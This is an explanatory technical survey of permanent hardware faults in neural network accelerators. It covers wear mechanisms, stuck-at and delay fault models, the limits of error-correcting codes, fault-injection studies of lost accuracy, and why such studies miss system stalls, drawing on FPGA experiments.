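# Permanent hardware faults in neural network accelerators: stalls, memory corruption and wrong outputs

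## What a neural network accelerator is and how permanent faults arise

A neural network accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that runs neural networks quickly. Graphics processors (GPUs) used for this work also count. A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and inference uses the finished network, for example to label a photograph. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication (Omland, Peng and colleagues, 2022, *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators*), so designers fill much of the chip with small circuits that multiply and add.

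A permanent fault in such a chip is a physical defect, such as a broken wire or a worn-out transistor, that a restart does not remove. Engineers also call it a persistent or hard fault. It can cause arithmetic errors, which may make the network label photographs less accurately. A defect in the circuits that fetch instructions, work out memory addresses or signal the end of a job can also stop the chip or send correct numbers to the wrong place in memory.

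### One image through the chip

Two accelerators have unusually good public descriptions. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Google has used in its data centers since 2015. *A Hardware-Software Blueprint for Flexible Deep Learning Specialization* (Moreau, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA), an open design that anyone can load onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuit can be changed after manufacture. An image takes much the same route through both accelerators, though the details differ.

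The route starts at the host processor, the ordinary CPU of the computer that contains the accelerator. The host puts the image and the weights in memory, prepares a list of instructions and writes a command that starts the accelerator. In the VTA, each instruction is 128 bits long, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025). A fetch module reads the instructions from main memory and sorts them by type into queues for loading, computing and storing. With the TPU, the host sends instructions over a connection called the PCIe bus into a buffer on the chip, so the TPU does not fetch them itself. The instruction memory stores instructions on the chip, and the control unit is the set of circuits that puts the steps in order.

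Next, the load module copies the weights and a piece of the image into small, fast memories on the chip, called buffers. It uses direct memory access (DMA), which moves blocks of data without the processor's help. The blocks don't have to be next to each other. In an example from *Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA* (2026), a single load copies blocks 1 and 3 of a matrix into positions 0 and 1 of the input buffer. The load works only if both the source and the destination are correct.

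The compute module then needs to find its numbers in the buffers. A short program of micro-operations supplies starting addresses for the inputs, the weights and the running totals, and the hardware steps forward from there in nested loops. At step *i* of the outer loop and step *j* of the inner loop, the address is

address = start + *i* × (outer step) + *j* × (inner step).

The circuit that works out this sum is an address generator. It never touches the image data itself, yet every multiplication depends on it.

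Each processing element (PE) multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The TPU has 65,536 PEs in a 256 by 256 grid, called a systolic array. Weights enter from the top, image data enter from the left, and the PEs pass data and partial sums to their neighbors every clock cycle. This design saves energy because the chip uses each number it reads from the buffer in many multiplications before it has to read the buffer again. It also puts a defective PE in the path of every partial sum that travels down its column.

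The finished sums collect in memories called accumulators. Another unit then applies the layer's function, and the results become the next layer's input. After the last layer, DMA writes the scores for "cat", "dog" and so on back to main memory, where the host reads them.

All these modules work at the same time, so they need signals to coordinate them. In the VTA, the compute module starts on a piece of data only after the load module signals that it has arrived. The TPU's matrix unit likewise pauses when its data are not ready. The pause is normally short, but if a defect blocks the signal, nothing in this scheme ends it.

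Jouppi and colleagues report that data buffers occupy 37% of the TPU's area, computing circuits 30%, input and output 10%, and control just 2%. They add that control is much larger in a CPU or GPU. A defect at a random spot on a TPU is therefore far more likely to hit a buffer or a multiplier than the control unit. But the instruction memory also holds addresses and job lengths. The TPU's matrix-multiply instruction has 12 bytes, including 5 for addresses and 4 for the length of the job, so a defect in one of those 12 bytes at random would have a three-in-four chance of corrupting an address or a length.

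### Where lasting defects come from

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces permanent faults to three causes: manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, weak spots that fail early in use, and wear over time.

Meta (2022) described the usual testing of a server or CPU as a few hours at the vendor and then, at best, a couple of days at the integrator, with some tests run only on samples. A defect that appears only with one rare combination of data, or only when the chip is hot, can easily go undetected in tests this short.

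Wear takes several forms, which Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, review in detail:

- In electromigration, the current in a metal wire pushes atoms along until a gap opens in the wire or a bulge touches the wire next to it.
- In oxide breakdown, the electric field across the thin insulator under a transistor's gate creates defects that eventually join into a conducting path.
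- Hot carriers are fast-moving charges that lodge in the same insulator, or damage its edge, and so change the voltage at which the transistor switches.
- In bias temperature instability, voltage on the gate traps charge in and around the insulator and makes the transistor harder to switch on, though part of the change reverses when the voltage goes away.

A circuit ages whether or not its signals are changing. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) notes that bias temperature instability builds up while a signal stays constant, and hot-carrier damage accumulates while it switches between 0 and 1.

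Heat and heavy use speed up the damage, and for electromigration there is a simple formula. Black's equation gives the mean time to failure of a wire as

MTTF = (*A* / *J*ⁿ) × exp(*E* / *kT*),

where *J* is the current density, *T* the absolute temperature, *E* the energy an atom needs to move, *k* Boltzmann's constant and *A* a constant for the material and the wire. For copper, Babu and colleagues put *n* between 1 and 2, so doubling the current density cuts the expected life to between a half and a quarter. With their range for *E*, 0.8 to 1.2 electronvolts, a rise from 85°C to 105°C shortens it by a factor of roughly four to eight.

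Transistors drift more gradually, and the drift slows the circuit long before the circuit stops working. In the models that Babu and colleagues cite, the shift from bias temperature instability grows with time to the power 0.17, so it is only about one and a half times as large after ten years as after one. Hot-carrier damage grows faster, with powers from 0.3 to 0.7, so it is two to five times as large after ten years as after one.

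Textbooks describe chip failure rates over time with a bathtub curve. Failures are common at first, as defective chips fail, then stay rare for years and rise again as chips wear out. Babu and colleagues place this rise after 7 to 10 years of operation. That would be little problem for a data center that replaces its GPUs every few years, but much more of one for cars, where they expect chips to last more than 15 years.

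Evidence from one large operator does not fit the curve well. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 GPUs at ByteDance that had produced wrong results without any error signal. Stress tests before deployment caught only 25% of the cases. Another 25% appeared within the first two months, 10% within six months, and 40% about a year after deployment. The researchers attribute the pattern to gradual wear under intense computation. However, a manufacturing defect might also take a year of heavy use to appear, and the sample is only 23 chips from one company. Under either explanation, passing a test at delivery does not guarantee seven years without faults.

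### Kinds of fault

Physical damage takes many forms, so engineers use simplified models of it. The most common is the stuck-at fault, in which one signal in the circuit always reads 0 or always reads 1, whatever the rest of the circuit does.

The effect of a stuck signal depends on where it is. If the bit worth 64 is stuck at 1 in a register holding an 8-bit weight, a weight of 5 becomes 69, and the products that use it are badly wrong. A weight of 70 is unchanged because that bit is already 1. If the bit worth 4 is stuck at 0 in an address generator that should count from 0 to 7, it counts 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3 instead. The arithmetic is still correct, but the accelerator uses the first half of the data twice and never uses the second half. If the signal for "job finished" is stuck at 0, the host keeps waiting for the scores even if they are all correct.

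A signal with a delay fault can still change, but it arrives late. Digital circuits run on a clock, and each result has to arrive before the next tick. If a worn transistor or a partly broken wire slows a path too much, the circuit captures the old value or a wrong one. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) lists aging, manufacturing variation, and changes in voltage and temperature among the causes of such timing errors in TPU-like arrays.

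Because those conditions vary, many delay faults are also intermittent. An intermittent fault is a lasting defect that causes errors only some of the time, depending on the data, temperature, voltage or clock speed. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed their defective GPUs, some chips gave a wrong result on every replay, while others had error rates as low as one in a hundred million.

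A transient fault leaves no lasting damage. For example, a particle of radiation may flip a stored bit without damaging the cell that holds it. A restart clears the error because it reloads the weights and instructions and resets the registers. It doesn't fix a permanently damaged cell, which still can't hold the correct bit when it is reloaded. Intermittent faults can mislead an operator because a restarted chip may run cooler for a while, or work on different data, and appear to have recovered.

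Until recently, most research on GPU reliability dealt with transient faults. *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management and Control* (Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the short working life of a typical GPU, which seldom exceeded two years. Chips in vehicles and aircraft stay in use much longer, and intense use in data centers ages chips faster.

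### From fault to failure

Everyday English treats "fault", "error" and "failure" as near synonyms. Reliability engineers do not, and their usual definitions come from a 2004 paper: Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a fault as the cause of an error, an error as a wrong part of the system's internal state, and a failure as the moment when the service that users receive is no longer correct. In the example of the weight, the stuck bit is the fault, the 69 in place of 5 is an error, and a photograph of a cat with the label "dog" is a failure. While the weight is 70, the fault is dormant. (The same paper uses "intermittent" more loosely than chip engineers do, to include transient faults.)

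A hardware fault ends in failure only if it produces an error that software can see and that error then reaches the output. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues measure separately how often each step happens. If, say, 20% of faults produced such an error and half of those errors reached the output, about 10% of faults would end in failure.

Researchers commonly sort the effects of faults into three classes. A masked fault has no effect on the output. Silent data corruption (SDC) means the program finishes with a wrong result and no error signal. A detected unrecoverable error (DUE) is a crash or a hang. Usage varies a little. Zheng and colleagues, for example, count crashes separately from DUEs. Experiments on complete accelerators add finer categories based on whether the run stalls and how far accuracy falls.

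Whether a fault counts as masked depends on which output a test compares. If a fault lowers the score for "cat" from 0.91 to 0.88, the label stays the same, so the fault is masked in a test that compares only labels. A test that compares every score would record an output deviation, meaning a difference from the fault-free result. Many deviations are harmless. Omland and colleagues give the example of a fault that flips only the last bit of a 32-bit floating-point number. The relative error is 2⁻²³, or about one part in eight million, which is too small to count as a failure in most programs.

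A system stall, in which a run never returns a result and someone has to reset the accelerator, counts as a DUE even though the chip may send no error message. In that case, a timer or a person has to detect that the run has taken too long. Avižienis and colleagues call the complete absence of service a "silent failure", a term easily confused with silent data corruption, in which a result arrives but is wrong.

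Abnormal run times are harder to classify. A run that ends early, perhaps because a corrupted length field specified too little work, will usually leave some of the result uncomputed, which counts as SDC if no check catches it. A run that ends late with the correct answer would count as masked in a comparison of outputs. Avižienis and colleagues would call it a timing failure if the delay violated the specification, as it might well in a car that has to brake.

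Memory corruption is best understood as an error inside the system that can end in any of the three classes. The VTA and its host share main memory, so a wrong address in the DMA unit can send a write to memory unrelated to the neural network. If the write lands in unused space, the fault is masked. If it changes another program's data, that program may produce wrong results even though it never used the accelerator. If it hits the operating system or a protected region, a crash is likely.

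One kind of failure can also lead to another. In a case from ByteDance, a defective GPU miscalculated a remainder that was supposed to keep word numbers within the size of the vocabulary. This raised no error, but a few lines later the program used the oversized number to look up an entry beyond the end of a table and crashed. The error message pointed to the lookup, where the code was correct. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers can spend days or weeks searching for software bugs in such cases.

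### What error-correcting codes leave uncovered

The standard protection for memory is an error-correcting code (ECC). A simpler scheme, parity, adds one bit to make the number of 1s in a word even. If one bit flips, the count becomes odd, which reveals the error but not its position. An ECC stores several check bits, each computed from a different selection of the data bits. When the hardware reads the word, it recomputes the check bits, and the pattern of mismatches identifies the flipped bit so that the hardware can restore it. A common version corrects any one wrong bit in a word and detects any two. The TPU has this protection on both its internal and external memories.

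ECC also helps against permanent faults. If one cell in a word is stuck, the code corrects the value on every read. But if radiation flips another cell in that word, the word has two errors, which the code can detect but not correct.

More importantly, the check bits show only whether a number has changed since the chip stored it. If a faulty multiplier produces 69 instead of 5, the chip computes check bits for 69, and every later check passes. This fits the experience at ByteDance, where ECC protected the memories and the silent errors came from the computing logic. In its ordinary form, the code also accepts a correct word from the wrong address.

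Designers could protect more of the chip, but this would take extra area and could reduce performance. According to Omland and colleagues, large caches need relatively little extra area for protection. The small buffers next to the systolic arrays may number in the thousands, and each array contains dozens of multiply-and-add units, so protecting all of them would greatly reduce performance. Designers of accelerators have accepted less protection there partly because neural networks tolerate small numerical errors better than most programs do. That argument is reasonable for a slightly wrong product, but it is much weaker for a wrong address and doesn't apply to a missing "finished" signal. Control circuits are also hard to protect in this way, as Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues point out for the units that schedule work on a GPU.

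Tolerance of numerical errors is usually measured as accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Suppose a chip receives 100 photographs. It labels 99 of them normally, but the hundredth activates a defect in the control unit, and the chip never produces a label. The accuracy over the 99 answers may be exactly what a chip without the defect would achieve. The hundredth photograph can't be scored because it has no label, and every photograph queued behind it is also waiting.

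## Simulations that measure lost accuracy

Most studies of faulty accelerators measure how much accuracy a network loses when a fault is introduced. Researchers run a trained network with the fault on a set of test examples, count the correct answers, and compare the resulting accuracy with the fault-free accuracy. Some studies put the fault in a detailed model of the circuit, while many only change the network's numbers.

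### Four faulty units out of 65,536

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults*, showed that a few defects can do serious harm. They described a TPU-like array of 256 by 256 multiply-and-add units, converted the description into logic gates, and fixed signals inside some units at 0 or 1. Then they ran two networks on the faulty array. One reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and has 784 inputs, three layers of 256 neurons (a neuron is one output of a layer) and 10 outputs. The other recognizes speech from the TIMIT recordings and has 1,845 inputs, three layers of 2,000 neurons and 183 outputs.

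Accuracy on the speech task fell from 74.13% to 39.69% when only four units, about 0.006% of the array, were faulty. The lower accuracy was still far above the roughly 0.5% expected from random guessing among the 183 outputs.

Zhang and colleagues traced the drop in accuracy to the size of the errors. The stuck signals often affected the high-order bits of a unit's result, so the faulty outputs of the last layer were much larger than the correct ones. They also pointed out that a permanent fault can affect every run, unlike a transient fault, which spoils an occasional result. Most of their paper is about a remedy that removes the weights mapped to faulty units and retrains the rest.

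### How one stuck bit spreads

A worked example shows why so few units can do so much damage. Take the same 256 by 256 array and a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs. The weight matrix is too large for the array, so the chip cuts it into 16 blocks of 256 by 256 and loads them one after another. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues describe, counting from 0,

row = input number mod 256, column = output number mod 256,

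where "mod 256" means the remainder after division by 256.

Suppose the unit in row 100 of column 10 has a defect, and bit *b* of the partial sum that it sends downward is stuck at 1. Column 10 computes outputs 10, 266, 522 and 778, so those four outputs pass through the defect and the other 1,020 do not. Each of the four needs four passes, one for inputs 0 to 255, one for inputs 256 to 511, and so on. In each pass, the faulty unit adds 2ᵇ to the partial sum if bit *b* should have been 0, and changes nothing if it should have been 1. The units below add their own products on top, so the error reaches the bottom of the column intact. The accumulator then adds up the four passes, and the total error is

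error = *m* × 2ᵇ,

where *m* is the number of passes, from 0 to 4, in which the bit should have been 0. (The formula holds for every bit except the sign bit, and as long as the sum does not overflow.)

A defect in bit 3 causes an error of at most 4 × 8 = 32 over four passes. In bit 16, a single pass can cause an error of 65,536, which is four times the largest possible product of two signed 8-bit numbers (16,384), and four passes can cause an error of up to 262,144.

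How much of the error remains depends on the next step. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical 8-bit accelerator, which divides each 32-bit total by a power of two, rounds the result and clips it to the range from −128 to 127. If the divisor is 1,024, the error from bit 3 shrinks to at most 0.03 and nearly always disappears in the rounding. The error from bit 16 becomes 64 for each affected pass. If all four passes are affected, the error is 256, which is enough to push any output to the maximum of 127.

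Whether the fault affects a pass often depends on the sign of the partial sum. If the sum is positive and below 65,536, bit 16 should be 0, so the fault adds its error. Computers normally store a small negative sum with 1s in all its high-order bits, so bit 16 is already 1 and the fault has no effect. The same defect can therefore cause an error when the network processes one photograph but not the next.

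The four wrong outputs then become inputs to every neuron in the next layer. Because that layer runs on the same array, it uses the same faulty units again, as *Monitor Placement for Fault Localization in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2023) notes. In the speech network, a column handles seven or eight of the 2,000 neurons in each hidden layer. Accuracy fell by almost half, even though four faulty units can directly corrupt at most 32 neurons per layer, or 1.6%.

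In an image network, a faulty column affects more output numbers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces an output channel, which is a grid of numbers. The array assigns channels to columns by the same rule. The third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network that Zhang and colleagues also used, has 384 output channels, so a fault in column 10 affects channels 10 and 266 at every position in the image, while a fault in column 200 affects only channel 200.

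### Calculating the probability of an error

Zhang and colleagues sampled faults and measured the results. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Kundu, Soyyiğit and colleagues, 2020) instead calculates the exact probability of an error, for a much smaller array of 4 by 4 units with 4-bit weights and inputs.

The model is a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one state to another. The only random step is the choice of inputs. A 4-bit input has 16 possible values, each with a probability of 1/16 if all are equally likely. The model then passes the chosen inputs layer by layer through two versions of the array, one with a stuck bit and one without. The chain ends in a "no error" state if the final outputs match and in an "error" state if they differ. A program called PRISM adds up the probabilities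 of all paths to the "error" state.

The model covers stuck bits in the weight register, the multiplier and the accumulator of one unit. For the weight register, the error in the column's total is

- +2ᵇ × *x* if the bit is stuck at 1 and should be 0,
- −2ᵇ × *x* if the bit is stuck at 0 and should be 1,
- 0 otherwise,

where *x* is the input that the unit multiplies by the weight. A stuck weight bit thus does no harm when the input is zero, unlike the stuck partial-sum bit in the earlier example.

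For the accumulator, the type of fault matters more. In the array that Kundu and colleagues model, every unit outputs a value at each clock tick, even when it has no data to process. A healthy idle unit outputs 0, but one with bit b stuck at 1 outputs 2ᵇ, which is also added to the total at the bottom of the column. For a unit in the top row, the error can reach 5 × 2ᵇ in one layer, whereas a bit stuck at 0 can subtract 2ᵇ only once. A design that ignored the outputs of idle units would avoid these extra additions.

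For both types of fault, the calculated error probability rose from the lowest bit of the weight to the highest. It also rose as the network grew from one layer to five, because each layer spreads the error to all the neurons of the next. Faults lower in the column, nearer the output, were generally harder to mask. There were exceptions at high bits. With bit 8 of a top-row accumulator stuck at 1, the error can be 4 × 256 = 1,024, which wraps around to 0 in a 10-bit register. This cancels the error, and the probability fell to 0.125 for that set of weights.

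"Error" here means any deviation in the output, so these probabilities are not misclassification rates. Kundu and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by putting stuck bits in the weights of an ordinary digit classifier. With faults in the seventh bit, accuracy fell from 97.72% to an average of 10.15% for stuck-at-0 and 11.13% for stuck-at-1, close to the score of about 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

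The exact calculation does not scale to real chips. PRISM can handle up to about 10¹⁰ states, but nine 4-bit inputs have 16⁹, or about 7 × 10¹⁰, combinations, and one column of a TPU takes 256 8-bit inputs.

### What these experiments do well

Accuracy simulations work well for ranking the parts of a network and its arithmetic by how much a fault in each would lower accuracy. They consistently show that faults in high-order bits do the most damage. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) tested stuck bits in weight registers and in the links that carry data right and down through a systolic array. In floating-point numbers, stuck exponent bits did the most damage because they change a number's scale. For example, if the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number is stuck at 1, 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, but 2 is unchanged because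 its bit is already 1.

The loss of accuracy also depends on where the fault is. Kundu, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Special Session*, flipped the sign bits of 20 weights in one column of the weight matrix at a time. Flips in columns 0 to 9 lowered accuracy by similar amounts, while flips in later columns had almost no effect, even though the hidden layers used those columns too. The network's ten outputs, one per class, use the first ten columns, so a fault there directly corrupts a final score, and no later layer can reduce the error.

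Jonckers and colleagues compared how vulnerable different registers are by flipping single bits at random moments in a simulated array. These faults were transient, but the ranking is still useful to a designer. In a simple digit-recognition network, up to about 25% of flips in the 32-bit accumulators changed the label, while flips in the 8-bit registers rarely did. In LeNet, a small convolutional network, the highest rate was only about 2.5% on the same digits but 30% on color photographs, which the network classified much less accurately even without faults. A failure rate measured on one network and task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

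Researchers can also use these rankings when dividing a network between accelerators. In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) measured each layer's sensitivity to bit flips and used the results to help divide five image networks between two modeled accelerators. Under simulated faults, accuracy was on average 9.81 percentage points higher than with a division based only on speed and energy, but delay increased by 2.38% and energy use by 3.34%.

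The other major advantage is speed, which matters because a campaign may need millions of runs. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) reduced that number by grouping the values in each layer by how much a bit flip would change them, then concentrating the tests on groups that were common and hard to predict. This took up to 72.1 times fewer injections than an earlier sampling method, and 44.9 times fewer on average for faults in activations, the values that layers pass on. For one small network, they could check their estimates against a test of every possible flip. They acknowledge that software injection is less accurate than hardware simulation, but it can be used before the accelerator's design is finished.

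Real hardware can also speed up the tests. Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (2025), in *Late Breaking Result*, loaded NVDLA, an open accelerator design from Nvidia, onto an FPGA and added a circuit that could replace the output of any of its 64 multipliers with a constant. The FPGA ran the whole of ResNet-18, an image network with 75.5% accuracy on this task, 217 times a second. An earlier software simulator ran only two layers, 5.8 times a second. In 210 tests with constants of 0, 1 and −1, accuracy fell further as more multipliers were faulty. Faults in some multipliers reduced accuracy more than faults in others, with no clear pattern. These constants are fairly mild faults because they replace a product with a small number. A multiplier with a stuck high-order bit could output a huge number and do much more damage.

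### Faults in numbers and faults in instructions

The results also depend on where in the system a researcher injects the fault. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*, compared two common choices for networks on a GPU. At the application level, they changed bits in the network's weights and in its feature maps, the grids of numbers that pass between layers. At the instruction level, they altered the machine code so that one bit in a register, or at the input or output of an arithmetic unit, behaved as if stuck. They tested three image networks, each with and without three software protections that limit how large a layer's values can become.

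Stuck bits in registers caused a hang or a crash in up to 47.5% of cases for the network MobileNetV2, while changes to the weights never did. Registers hold memory addresses as well as image data, and most of these failures came from attempts to use an illegal address. Instruction-level faults also changed the predicted label more often than single bit flips in the weights did, in up to 31% of cases compared with at most 10%.

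A single stuck bit can corrupt thousands of operations, so comparing it with one flipped weight is not quite fair. Esposito and colleagues therefore counted how often each stuck bit changed a value, and flipped a similar share of bits in the weights. The table gives the resulting accuracy without software protection.

| Network | No fault | Bit flips in weights | Stuck bit in an arithmetic unit |
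|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 81.28% | 66.56% | 34.32% |
| ResNet-18 | 88.14% | 30.66% | 67.27% |
| LeNet-5 | 98.00% | 75.54% | 86.20% |

Weight flips underestimated the accuracy loss for MobileNetV2 and overestimated it for the other two networks, so no simple correction factor would fix the application-level results.

Stuck register bits that rarely changed a value caused little or no loss of accuracy. ResNet-18 kept an accuracy of 87.08%, and LeNet-5 lost none. Register faults that corrupted data more often made the GPU hang or crash, so there was no accuracy to measure.

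Esposito and colleagues also found that the ranking of the three protections changed with the level at which faults were injected. They name Adaptive Clipper as the best protection for MobileNetV2 under instruction-level faults in their results section but Swap ReLU6 in their conclusion. The paper is therefore better evidence that the ranking changes than that any one protection is best.

Instruction-level tests took about 96 hours on one desktop GPU, while application-level tests took about three hours on a cluster with six larger GPUs. The hardware explains only part of the difference in time.

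Software injection can overestimate how often transient faults change a network's output. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) injected nearly 42 million faults into ten image networks, either in software or in a register-level model of an 8 by 8 systolic array. Faults injected in software changed the top label in 2.98% of runs on average, compared with 0.55% for faults injected in the hardware model. Many hardware errors disappear before they reach a layer's output, for instance when the chip multiplies a faulty weight by zero, and software injection skips that stage.

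### Why stalls do not appear

A typical accuracy simulator multiplies one layer's inputs by its weights, alters some of the numbers to imitate a fault, and moves on to the next layer. The network's description sets the number of steps, and the simulated fault cannot change it. The program therefore always reaches the last layer and picks the class with the highest score, however wrong the numbers are. It has no DMA unit that could write to a wrong address, no instruction memory in which a job length could change, and no host waiting for a "finished" signal. Because the simulator cannot stall, a stall rate of zero in its results is not evidence about how often the chip would stall.

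More detailed hardware models do not necessarily solve this. Zhang and colleagues simulated individual gates but left out faults in memory, because error-correcting codes can handle them, and faults in control logic, because it takes up so little of the design. A circuit's area is reasonable for estimating how often defects will hit it, but not what effect they will have. If defects fell evenly across the control and computing circuits of the first TPU, about one in sixteen would hit control, which is a lot if such a defect can stop the whole chip.

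Tonetto and colleagues started with a complete system that included a processor core, memories and a DMA engine, then removed everything except the array to make simulation faster. On an 8 by 8 array, simulating the first layer of the network ResNet-50 took an hour and 16 minutes with the full system and 5.86 seconds with the array alone. They still tested two control signals inside each processing element. A fault in one makes the element skip a multiplication, and a fault in the other overwrites its running total with the total from the element above. Both faults produce wrong numbers without delaying them.

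The FPGA experiment by Masar and colleagues differs because it used a working accelerator with real memory and processor cores, and such a system could stall. But the added circuit could change only the outputs of the multipliers, and a wrong product does not make the accelerator stall.

The scoring can also leave out stalls. Jonckers and colleagues sorted every run into one of three outcomes: no change, a numerical difference with the same label, or a different label. A run that never finished would not fit any of these.

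### How common the approach is

*A Systematic Literature Review on Hardware Reliability Assessment Methods* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) covers 139 papers on the reliability of neural network hardware, published from 2017 to 2022. Of these, 125 used fault injection, 11 used mathematical analysis and 3 combined the two. Most of the fault injection studies worked in software, without a model of the accelerator, and lost accuracy was one of the most common measures. Very few papers examined an accelerator's control circuits, and the review lists this as a gap for future work.

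Many newer papers follow the same pattern. Bires and colleagues still describe single-bit flips as the standard fault model for software studies. *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance* (2026), which concerns spacecraft, flips one random bit per run and assumes that error-correcting codes protect the main memories. Debnath and colleagues exclude permanent failures, arguing that they require spare or replacement hardware, and *AFarePart* (2025) excludes stuck-at faults for a similar reason. These limits are sensible for studies of transient faults, but readers can learn little from the resulting accuracy figures about a chip with a lasting defect, even when the papers' introductions mention aging as a cause of errors.

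Exceptions in the review include a simulation of a multicore chip that counted hangs and crashes separately from wrong labels, and some FPGA studies that recorded faults after which the accelerator returned no result. More recently, *Strix* (2026) ran complete accelerators on a cluster of 20 FPGAs, using special instructions to force chosen signals to 0 or 1. Its experiments allowed at most one rollback after a detected error, because a permanent fault could cause endless retries.

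## Faults injected into a complete accelerator system

To count stalls, researchers need a complete system in which the accelerator uses real memory and a host waits for its output. In *Persistent Fault Analysis of Neural Networks on FPGA-based Acceleration System* (2020), Xu, Zhu and colleagues put an accelerator, its DMA unit and an ARM host processor on a single board, injected persistent faults, and recorded stalls, other abnormal runs and lost accuracy. They published a longer version as *Reliability Evaluation and Analysis of FPGA-Based Neural Network Acceleration System* (2021).

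### The board and the networks

The board was a Xilinx ZC706, whose main chip combines ARM processor cores with an FPGA. The ARM cores acted as the host, and the FPGA held the accelerator and the circuits for injecting faults.

Xu and colleagues released their code, and its public guide, *Persistent fault analysis on FPGA-based DNN acceleration system*, lists four networks. YOLO finds objects in an image and draws boxes around them, ResNet labels images, DCGAN generates them, and the LSTM network processes sequences such as speech or text.

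The person running a test chooses the network, the range of inputs, the number of errors per run and a random seed for the injection. The board starts from a memory card that also stores the inputs and outputs. A watchdog timer ends any run that takes too long. When it expires, the program writes the number of the fault configuration to a separate file, so the researchers can look up which faults caused the timeout.

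### Making a healthy chip behave like a broken one

Xu and colleagues could inject faults without damaging the chip, an FPGA, by changing bits in its configuration memory. These bits determine what each small piece of logic does and which wires connect to each other, so changing one changes the circuit.

Much of the logic consists of look-up tables, which store the correct output for every combination of inputs. A table for the AND of two inputs, *a* and *b*, stores the outputs 0, 0, 0, 1 for the input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the second stored bit flips, the table contains 0, 1, 0, 1 and the output equals *b*, just as it would if input *a* of an AND gate were stuck at 1. *Robustness against Faults in Configuration Memories of FPGA-based LLMs* (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites modeling work in which a large share of configuration errors in an accelerator's computing module acted like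 stuck-at faults on the inputs or outputs of multipliers and adders.

Radiation can flip a configuration bit without damaging the memory cell, but the altered circuit then malfunctions in every run until the configuration is reloaded. Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, point out that this blurs the usual line between transient and permanent faults.

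The FPGA's data memories need a different method. If a researcher flips a stored bit once, the error disappears as soon as the program writes new data there. A mask imitates a broken cell better because it changes the value on every read:

value read = (stored value AND *m*₀) OR *m*₁.

The mask *m*₀ has a 0 at each bit stuck at 0 and a 1 elsewhere, while *m*₁ has a 1 at each bit stuck at 1 and a 0 elsewhere. If the bit worth 64 is stuck at 1, a stored 5 reads as 69, and reloading it from the host doesn't correct the error.

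These methods imitate the effect of a defect well, but they do not reproduce how often defects occur in each part of a manufactured chip. Many of an FPGA's configuration bits control switches between wires, which a chip with fixed wiring does not have. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) warns that fault rates from FPGA experiments do not apply directly to packaged commercial accelerators. The mechanisms are more likely to apply, since a chip with fixed wiring also has DMA addresses, loop counters and a "finished" signal.

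### Stalls, late runs and wrong answers

Each test needs a reference result from a fault-free run on the same input, often called the golden output. Xu and colleagues use the term "system exception" for a run that behaves abnormally, rather than one that only returns different numbers. The first three outcomes in the table are system exceptions.

| Outcome | What the host observes |
|---|---|
| System stall | The "finished" signal never arrives |
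| Overtime run | The signal arrives later than it should |
| Early termination | The signal arrives too soon, usually with some of the work undone |
| Output deviation | The run ends on time, but the output differs from the reference |
| Masked fault | The run ends on time, and the output matches the reference |

The table has no row for lost accuracy because it does not show in a single run. The distinction between a stall and an overtime run depends on the watchdog's time limit. If a healthy run takes one second and the limit is ten, a run that would have finished after eleven seconds counts as a timeout.

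Xu and colleagues concluded that the system's reliability depended more on system exceptions than on lost accuracy. The exceptions came mainly from faults in the DMA unit, the control unit and the instruction memory. Faults in these parts also caused a moderate loss of accuracy in runs that finished. In the longer paper, they add that the effect on accuracy varied greatly between applications, and that conventional triple modular redundancy, which they also tested, was difficult to use effectively.

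Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, criticize the experiment because Xu and colleagues watched for exceptions only from the host, which may notice a hang late, and injected faults into memory across the entire design, which makes it hard to tie a failure to a particular component. The second criticism matters more here, because the ranking of the DMA unit, control unit and instruction memory depends on linking each failure to the right component. If a run with several faults stalls, any one of them could be the cause, or two of them together.

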